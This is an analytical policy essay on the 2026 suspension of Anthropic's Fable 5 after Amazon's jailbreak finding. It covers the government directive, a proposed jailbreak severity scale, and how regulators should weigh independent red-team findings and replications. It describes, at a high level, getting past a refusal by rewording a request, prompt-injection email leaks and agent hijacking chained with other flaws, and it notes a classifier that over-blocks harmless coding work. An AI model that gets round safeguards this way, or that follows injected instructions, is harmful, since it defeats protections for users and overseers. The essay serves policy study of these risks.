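*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes a more systematic test by Mozilla's 0DIN. Of the jailbreaks 0DIN already knew about, 11 worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The figure for Fable 5 is a minimum because the shutdown cut the test short, and a count does not show how dangerous each jailbreak was. Still, Fable 5 was probably much harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout.

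### How Amazon's finding reached the government

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of Amazon's part. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to get restricted security information out of it, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, and he did that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

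Cai and Haslett (2026) give a different reason for the contact in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*. Their source said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback on the model. Amazon has not said which account is correct. It says only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

Amazon may not have been the only company to raise the alarm. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five others called senior officials that evening and the next morning. It does not name them or describe their evidence.

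Amazon did much of what coordinated disclosure requires, since it told Anthropic first and kept the method from the public. But if its tests began when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had at most two days before the government heard about the findings. Amazon also did not need the official reporting channels, because its chief executive could speak to the Treasury Secretary directly.

### The directive of 12 June

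Officials met on Friday morning, 12 June. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow and less dangerous than a general jailbreak, but he did not persuade the officials.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Another source denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the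 issue (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked to speak to Amodei at about noon. On that account, he had a little over five hours before the directive arrived, which is very little time to investigate a technical finding.

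The directive required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export law treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. A US official told Axios that when Amodei realised the models would have to go offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

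The legal basis for the directive is uncertain. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, understood the directive to be an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. They asked Lutnick what evidence he had of a military intelligence use, which the relevant rule appeared to require. They also asked whether other models had the same ability and whether his department had tested them all against one standard. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses online.

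In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the directive before a House committee. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the law did not require a review by other departments. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

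Officials had about a day to assess Amazon's finding before they issued the directive, but they were already concerned about the underlying model. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also threatened controls a few weeks earlier because a foreign telecoms company it suspected of links to China had access to Mythos. Anthropic says it ended the company's access when asked.

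Nolan also mentions a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak. The evidence for that suspicion is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Amazon's report probably explains why the government acted on that Friday, but it may not be the only reason it acted.

### What the finding showed

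Anthropic gave Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when the researchers reworded the request. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

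Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work. Programmers need a model that can repair insecure code and check that the repair works, and she thought Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse for defenders.

The same answers could still help an attacker. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repair to locate the weakness. The planted vulnerabilities also matter because a model may recognize a published vulnerability from its training data but has to find a planted one by itself.

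Moussouris also gave seemingly conflicting descriptions of the method. In her own post, she says that asking a model to repair and test code is "not a guardrail bypass". But Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models Could* quotes her telling TechCrunch that the paper's method "is a guardrail bypass technique". Most likely, the new wording did get past a refusal, but Fable 5 could safely have done what it had refused to do.

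On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic should have mentioned this earlier, since exploit code is more worrying than a list of known bugs.

Anthropic also published its comparison with other models on 30 June. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep these particular results from attackers.

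These tests used code whose flaws weaker models could also find, so they do not show whether the technique would have worked on flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe a test on harder code.

Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, gave some support to Anthropic's view. He told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that the White House seemed alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a vulnerability is real. He said only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete automated attacks. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask it for every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise.

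The administration disagreed about the danger but published hardly any evidence. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. This is a reasonable answer to the 0DIN comparison, since a model that is harder to jailbreak can still be more dangerous if it can do much more harm once jailbroken. In *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, an Atlantic article by Matteo Wong, a White House spokesperson calls the jailbreak "very serious" and says the details are classified. The government may therefore have stronger evidence than Anthropic described, but people outside the government cannot give it much weight without seeing it.

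### The open letter

Stamos organised an open letter, dated 14 June, asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. More than 40 security specialists had signed it by that evening and about 100 by the next day. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* later put the number at nearly 150. The signatories came from companies including Adobe, Google, Nvidia, Sophos and Zoom.

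The signatories of the letter, which SC Media gives the title "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", argued that the order took good tools away from defenders while attackers could use similar ones. They also wanted clearer rules for later cases. Their experience made them good judges of what other models could do with insecure code. But most had not read Amazon's paper, as Moussouris acknowledged, so the number of signatures is not evidence of what the paper contained.

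They also went further than Anthropic, writing that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model, so a jailbreak that fully unlocked Mythos would be much more serious on its account than on theirs. Both accounts imply that Amazon's finding was minor.

### What each side stood to gain or lose

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its cloud business had just announced that customers could use Fable 5 through its services (AWS, 2026). Amazon therefore had little reason to invent a flaw that would stop it from selling the model. But it also develops its own AI models and sells cloud services to governments, so it had reasons to appear helpful to officials. As an investor, distributor and competitor, Amazon was much less independent of Anthropic than an academic with an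 ordinary account.

Anthropic had the most to lose, because it had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and was preparing to go public. Calling the finding narrow was in its interest, though the claim may still be true.

The administration had a duty to stop dangerous technology from reaching hostile governments. It was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. According to Axios, officials saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether she described the paper correctly.

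Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her, in an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had still chosen her, and her company sells advice on handling vulnerabilities. But she was also publicly criticising the Commerce Department, where she sits on an advisory committee. Stamos was chief product officer of Corridor, a security start-up, and many signatories presumably wanted to use the suspended models at work.

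Nearly everyone who described the finding in detail opposed the suspension. A second reader chosen by neither Anthropic nor the government would have added more to the public evidence than another hundred signatures.

### What changed before access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to work with several agencies. According to Herrera and Nolan, press accounts said that officials first wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Anthropic had said at the launch that this was probably impossible. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof that month showing that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt.

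The government did not require a perfect fix, but it rejected Anthropic's first attempt. A US official told Axios that the company had hoped to show it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA found its changes inadequate. Anthropic then made further changes. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Search Engine Journal, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

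The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic does not say how many attempts this figure is based on. At a 1% success rate, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report and does not measure how well the classifier stops others.

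Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, although CAISI may have thought the old safeguards were strong in general but weak against this technique. A published CAISI report would be better evidence than either side's summary.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix but right about the effect on defenders. On 2 July she published a follow-up headlined "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

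Anthropic also made new commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both before release.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and share the repairs for independent testing.
- It will join the federal vulnerability clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, and show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them.
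- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

It also promised to watch its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock, and opened its unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks.

Officials already had early access, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known about the launch and had not objected. Sharing the safeguards as well as the model should help more, because Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards, though it would not have prevented a dispute over how serious the finding was.

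These commitments are voluntary, but companies now have a strong reason to make them. Kessler told the House committee that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's process. In early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company talked with officials daily, according to Axios.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government disagreed partly because they had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels:

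| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or "informational" |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

The level depends on scores for four properties, which Anthropic calls axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
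| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Only a trusted reporter knows it, or it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

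The scorer rates capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, which the scorer can raise but not lower. For example, the scorer could raise the level of a narrow jailbreak because it led a model to one critical, unknown vulnerability in software that millions of people use.

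Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times as serious as the one below, so an average level can obscure the most serious jailbreaks. Anthropic does not specify a multiplier, but if it were four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1. A company with nine CJS-1 jailbreaks and one CJS-4 would then have an average level of only 1.3, even though the CJS-4 would account for about 88% of the total seriousness.

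Adding the scores makes sense on an exponential scale because each added point multiplies the risk. If every extra point doubled the risk, a jailbreak that gained one point for breadth and one for ease would be four times as dangerous. It is unknown whether the risk from real jailbreaks follows such a regular pattern, and Anthropic describes the scale only as logarithmic "in spirit".

### A worked example with Log4Shell

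Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw that Alibaba Cloud reported in 2021. It imagines that somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw at different times:

| When the model finds Log4Shell | What other tools can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find it | There is a real capability gain, so the jailbreak gets a more severe level |
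| Today | Every vulnerability scanner detects it | Capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak is CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both cases, but in 2021 the jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a large share of the world's software before anyone could repair it. The attacker would now get only what any scanner can find for free.

The same reasoning would probably put Amazon's finding at CJS-0, because Anthropic says that other models could do everything Fable 5 did in the report. The other axes would then make no difference, even though the technique was simple enough for many users to discover by accident. If officials had evidence of even a small capability gain, all four axes would count and the level could be much higher. The scale therefore narrows the argument between Anthropic and the government to whether the technique let Fable 5 do anything that other available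 models could not, which can be tested.

### How the scale differs from CVSS

The standard measure of severity for ordinary software vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The 8.9 that CISA gave the St. Jude transmitter is a CVSS score. The basic score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a vulnerability with how much damage it does to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). In version 3.1, the damage part starts from this formula:

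impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

CVSS rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. If all three are 0, the whole score is 0. A jailbreak that extracts dangerous biological information but does not affect anyone's data would therefore score 0, which is a good reason to want another scale.

The student's email leak suits CVSS much better. If an attacker can send the planted message from anywhere and the user only has to ask for a summary, the leak could score 6.5, which is medium severity. The formula does not directly account for the attack's success rate, which was 6 of 20 tests. The CJS scale would not cover the leak, because it rates jailbreaks and the leak is a prompt injection.

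| | CVSS | CJS |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A vulnerability in a product | A technique that gets past a model's cyber safeguards |
| Result | 0 to 10 | Five levels, CJS-0 to CJS-4 |
| Main inputs | Ease of attack and damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability |
| Effect of similar tools elsewhere | None on the basic score | Can reduce the level to CJS-0 |

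Log4Shell has a CVSS score of 10, and that score did not fall once scanners could detect it. This is sensible because an unpatched server is as vulnerable now as it was in 2021. A jailbreak is different because it matters only for what it adds to an attacker's existing abilities.

Security teams have learned not to rely on CVSS alone. Resilient Cyber cites research that using CVSS severity to choose which vulnerabilities to fix was no better than choosing at random. Many severe vulnerabilities are never exploited, and the base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. CISA has replaced CVSS-based rules for fixing vulnerabilities at federal agencies with a method that gives more weight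 to circumstances.

CJS could have the same problem. It covers some of what CVSS leaves out, such as how easily attackers can obtain a technique, but not where people use the model. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. A regulator that acted on the CJS level alone could overreact to the chatbot jailbreak and underreact to the agent jailbreak.

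### Whether companies should write their own scale

The obvious objection to CJS is that the companies writing it also make the models it will be used to rate. Anthropic proposed it at the end of a costly dispute over a finding that the scale would probably rate as harmless. Resilient Cyber compares this arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, though it notes that some do.

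Despite this objection, comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable whoever suggests it, because blocking one source of information achieves little if attackers can get the same information elsewhere. The floor rule also makes it harder for a company to play down a finding, since nobody can lower a level after the scoring. Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is helping to write the scale, but this is only a modest safeguard because Amazon also owns part of Anthropic.

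The objection is stronger against how the scale is applied. The floor rule does not help if a company gives low scores in the first place, and the draft does not specify who should assign them. A developer may be the only one with the full report and the logs. It also gains the most from deciding that capability gain is zero, because a zero ends the scoring. Outsiders could check that decision by running the same tests on other models, but only if somebody gives them the technique.

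The companies also influence the standard of comparison by releasing new models. Suppose the best public model can find 40 of 100 difficult vulnerabilities, and each of the next three models, once jailbroken, can find 10 more than the last. Each jailbreak would show only a small capability gain, but attackers would end up able to find 70, or 75% more than at the start. Comparing each jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date, as well as with current ones, would reveal this growth.

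Resilient Cyber would prefer an industry body to take over the work, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit with a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. The founding members of that project include people from NIST, the NSA and CISA, but also from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Another founding member wrote the Resilient Cyber article. Moving the scale to OWASP would therefore keep the companies involved, but give government agencies and outside specialists a formal part in decisions that Anthropic and its partners now make.

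CJS covers only cyberattacks, so it has no level for the biologist's universal jailbreak. Even a neutral body would have to extend the scale before it could rate the most dangerous jailbreaks outside computer security.

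## How much weight regulators should give independent findings

Regulators cannot rank a jailbreak on a severity scale until someone has established what it does. Before then, a regulator has an outsider's report and, usually, the company's less alarming account of the same flaw. How much the regulator should rely on the report depends on what it plans to do next. It should have stronger evidence before issuing an order that could wrongly take a product off the market than before sending a letter that might waste some of the company's staff time.

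### Four uses of a finding

A single credible report should be enough to make a regulator ask questions. Suppose answering a letter costs the company $20,000, and early warning of a severe flaw would save its customers $2 million. The letter is then worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is severe is more than 1%. The regulator can ask for logs, internal test results and the date the company first heard of the problem, and at this stage it hardly matters whether the researcher also wants publicity. The main limit is the number of reports a regulator can handle. If it followed up every AI-written report, it would soon be as overloaded as curl's volunteers, so it can reasonably require each report to include a version, a date and the number of attempts and successes.

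In an investigation, the report is one piece of evidence among several, and its weight should depend on how much of it the regulator can check, as the FDA could with St. Jude's devices. The regulator should weigh the company's reply the same way. If the maker of the email assistant says the leak could never happen in practice, the regulator can ask the company to repeat the student's 20 tests in front of an official.

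A regulator needs stronger evidence to issue an order. If withdrawing a product would cost $50 million and would prevent $100 million of harm from a severe flaw, the regulator should be at least 50% sure that the flaw is severe. Someone who works for neither the finder nor the developer should normally have reproduced the finding, and the company should have had time to respond. Turning off one feature costs less, so it requires less certainty. The hardest cases involve irreversible harm. Even a 10% chance that a jailbreak would help someone make a pathogen could justify an immediate order, but the order should lapse after perhaps a week unless an independent test supports it. By comparison, the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

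General rules are different because they bind companies whose products nobody has tested. EchoLeak proved that one office assistant could leak data, but a legislator would need results from the same test on a sample of assistants to know whether most of them could. Regulators don't always have to wait for such a survey, or for people to be harmed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy can also rest on theory, simulations and adversarial tests, just as people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. That is true, but the theory of AI risk is much weaker than the theory of nuclear weapons. A few good findings can justify a light requirement, such as a duty to accept and answer flaw reports, but a licensing scheme needs evidence about how common and how serious the flaws are.

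### The case for more weight

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a policy of "trust but verify" in a report that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in September 2024. The policy would use AI companies' expertise while letting outsiders check their claims. Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models and publish little of it. In a 2024 index that the report cites, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects in use.

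AI companies also assess their own systems. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complaining that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Anthropic's 2026 policy framework accepts that "self-assessment is not enough", according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

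Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco and oil industries to show what can go wrong. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In both industries, outside research could have led to earlier action if companies had not drowned it out or cast doubt on it.

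These cases show that a company's reassurance can be worthless even when the company has the best data. They don't show how often outsiders are right, because Bommasani and colleagues picked industries in which the companies had something to hide. The researchers expressly avoid claiming that AI companies have the same motives.

One argument for giving weight to independent findings is that outside researchers number in the thousands, come from more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff and contractors, and have no commercial ties to the developer. Their varied backgrounds are probably the most valuable of these advantages for finding behavioural flaws. A developer's team in San Francisco may never ask a chatbot for dieting advice the way a worried 14-year-old in Nairobi would. Having thousands of testers also has a drawback, since they produce thousands of weak reports.

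Company testing also has advantages. In 2024, the US telecommunications agency NTIA judged in *Independent Evaluations* that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, but added that people who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving. Independent testing has improved since then, but a developer still knows its own system best. That knowledge is a reason to make developers show their results, but not to rely on their conclusions.

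### The case for caution

Researchers choose which results to publish. Someone who tests 30 chatbots and finds one that gives dangerous advice will write about that one, and chance alone can make the worst result look dramatic. Regulators can correct for much of this by asking for every test the researcher ran, including those that found nothing, and they should ask companies for the same. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists selective use of supportive data among the common faults that reviewers find in safety arguments.

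Regulators also don't know what share of alarming claims turn out to describe severe flaws. Without that base rate, they cannot tell whether an impressive report is probably right. The curl project's experience with bug reports is a poor guide, because flaws in AI models may be very different from ordinary bugs. An agency can collect the data at little cost by recording each report, what its staff concluded, and whether the flaw proved serious. After a few hundred cases, it will have a usable estimate of how often each kind of reported flaw proves serious.

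Many independent researchers have something to sell, so regulators should be wary of how they describe their findings and what they predict. That commercial interest matters much less when others can reproduce the result. In June 2026 the security firm Zenity, which had a commercial interest in the finding, correctly reported a vulnerability in which a hidden AI agent carried out an attacker's emailed instructions. OpenAI accepted the finding within a day and fixed the vulnerability within days, according to SecurityWeek.

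Limited access is a more serious objection because it can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate a risk. A researcher with an ordinary account may think a jailbreak is more dangerous than it is, since she cannot see the monitoring that would soon get a real attacker banned. She may also miss a worse flaw behind a filter. Her report is therefore good evidence of what the product did, but weaker evidence of what an attacker could achieve. A regulator that can demand the logs can use them to get the information she lacked.

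The last objection is that officials may lack the skill to judge the evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and retain enough specialists, and to keep up with new models. But an official who cannot assess a researcher's report cannot assess the company's rebuttal either. Giving outside findings less weight would not solve this, and would leave the official relying on the company, which has the most to lose. Paying for a second opinion would be a better way to make up for the missing expertise.

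### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose that of 1,000 alarming claims about AI products, 100 concern severe flaws and the rest concern minor ones. A research group that flags 90% of the severe flaws and 20% of the minor ones will flag 90 severe flaws and 180 minor ones, so only 90 of its 270 warnings, or about 33%, will be correct. The group is fairly accurate, but minor flaws are so much more common that its false alarms outnumber its correct warnings.

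Now suppose that a second group, equally accurate and with no connection to the first, checks all 270. It flags 81 of the 90 severe flaws and 36 of the 180 minor ones. Of the 117 flaws that both groups flagged, 81 are severe, or about 69%. Each independent warning multiplies the odds that a flaw is severe by the same amount:

new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.2) = old odds × 4.5

The odds are therefore 1 to 9 before any warning, 1 to 2 (a 33% chance) after one, and 2.25 to 1 (69%) after two. With the invented costs given earlier, a 33% chance is more than enough to justify a letter but too low to justify withdrawing the product, while a 69% chance is enough for both.

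The starting share of severe flaws matters a great deal:

| Share of claims that are truly severe | After one report | After an independent replication |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17% |
| 10% | 33% | 69% |
| 30% | 66% | 90% |

The second step raises the probability much less if the groups share a method. Suppose both use the same automated grader, which tends to misclassify vague chemistry as a working recipe. If the second group repeats the first group's mistake in 80% of the minor cases, it will flag 144 of them along with the 81 severe ones. The probability then rises only from 33% to 36%, although the groups could still truthfully announce that two teams had confirmed the flaw.

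Shared motives have a similar effect. Two firms that sell the same kind of protection may both describe an unclear result as severe. Groups that fail to confirm a popular finding may not say so. If five unconnected groups check a minor flaw, there is a 67% chance that at least one will wrongly flag it. A regulator that hears only from groups that confirm a finding should therefore raise its estimate to about 43% rather than 69%.

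An exact repetition is still useful. If a university sends the student's own test messages to the email assistant and gets the same leaks, that result rules out fraud and simple error. If the university writes new messages and uses a different inbox, it also tests whether she has understood the flaw. Frontier Model Forum says that agreement between independent parties is more convincing when they used different methods.

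A failed replication is also evidence. If the second group is as accurate as the first and does not flag the flaw, the probability that the flaw is severe falls from 33% to about 6%. This holds only if the second group tests properly and on the same version of the system. The failure of a published attack is only weak evidence that the company has fixed the flaw. CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but new attacks that testers designed for it succeeded far more often than the known ones.

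### Other testers and what they can see

A regulator can also turn to people with more access than the student has, though more access usually means more dependence on the company.

| Tester | What they can usually see | Whom they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | The product as customers see it | The company for an account, and sometimes a bounty or a sponsor |
| Government institute | Unreleased models, safeguard designs and versions with some protections removed | The developer's consent and the government's priorities |
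| Contracted assessor | Whatever the contract allows | The developer, which usually chooses the timing and may pay |
| Auditor, as Brundage and colleagues propose | Models, internal records, training processes and staff | The company's cooperation and, unless the payment system changes, its money |

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US government's CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. CAISI, a well-equipped institute, had early access to it and later tested the released version. Other protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to attackers, but CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could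 reach during the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

If CAISI had reported after the first stage, a regulator would reasonably have rated the flaws minor. A first severity rating should therefore be provisional, particularly when the finder has not yet had time to combine the flaw with others.

The UK AI Security Institute had even deeper access when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025. It could use models with some guardrails removed, read the safety monitors' reasoning and keep testing without losing its accounts. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have had these advantages, so some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find. That is a fair reason to discount the immediate danger but not to ignore the flaws, since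 attackers may learn more about the safeguards later. By the end of the testing, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated methods, and developing them set off many alerts.

Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes similar work at Anthropic, which changed the design of its Constitutional Classifiers because of the two institutes' attacks. These results are encouraging, but the detailed public accounts come from the companies, which had little reason to discuss findings they had not fixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as voluntary and intended both to inform governments about risks and to help developers improve their security. These purposes could conflict if an institute softened a public warning to secure access to the next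 model.

A government's interests abroad can also give sceptics reason to question its findings. CAISI, a US government body, found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones, and in some cases the hijacked models sent phishing emails. But people can download DeepSeek's models and test them, so this finding is easier to check than a favourable one about an unreleased American model.

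According to the Frontier Model Forum, contracted assessors can do three things: confirm the developer's own tests, examine the same safety claim by a different method, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. For example, a biologist might check whether a test of weapons knowledge measures anything more than general microbiology. Replication can reveal mistakes in how the developer ran a test, or show that small changes in wording alter the result.

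These assessments deserve considerable weight on the questions the developer asked but little on those it left out, because developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look. The Forum's account also excludes regulatory compliance, so a regulator should not take "tested by a third party" to mean that the company has obeyed the law. Developers have even more influence over small assessors, which can lose their income if one client is unhappy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would at least prevent that.

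Brundage and colleagues want audits that cover the whole company, and they propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change, which is sensible for products that companies update every few weeks.

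Such an audit could establish things the student could not, such as whether managers ignored her report. It would still need outsiders like her, because an auditor who spends a month reading safety procedures may not think to test an inbox with hidden instructions. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, where auditors missed enormous frauds at companies that were paying them, and suggest a body to supervise AI auditors, with power to remove their accreditation. The question of who pays is already a practical one in Illinois, where SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for a yearly compliance audit.

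Auditors also have to stop the company from preparing for the test. An evaluator who sends questions to a hosted model normally reveals them to its developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI, Brundage's auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. This removes one way to game the result, but the testers still had to trust Google for parts of the process.

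### A standing process for jailbreaks

On 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, the think tank CNAS published Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, a plan for judging jailbreak reports. It treats jailbreaks as a normal feature of AI models. The UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after only six hours of testing. If skilled testers can break most models, a regulator learns little from hearing that someone has broken one, and needs to know what the jailbreak makes possible.

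Hayum recommends that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process. They would take in reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and authorise public disclosure. The rating would depend on four things:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for one request, many requests in one field, or several fields.
- **Depth:** whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task by an AI agent.
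- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting help is, and whether people could get it elsewhere.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

The government would then choose a response that matches the severity of the problem, from a simple repair to identity checks or, in the worst cases, an end to public access. It could also help likely victims strengthen their defences.

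The best parts of CNAS's plan are reproducing the attack and trying it on other models, which would have tested the main point in dispute between Anthropic and the government. The plan's four ratings would also cover the biologist's jailbreak, which the companies' cyber scale does not. But CNAS does not explain how to combine the ratings, or what result would justify cutting off access. Officials could decide on a response first and then find ratings to fit it. Publishing the thresholds in advance would make that harder.

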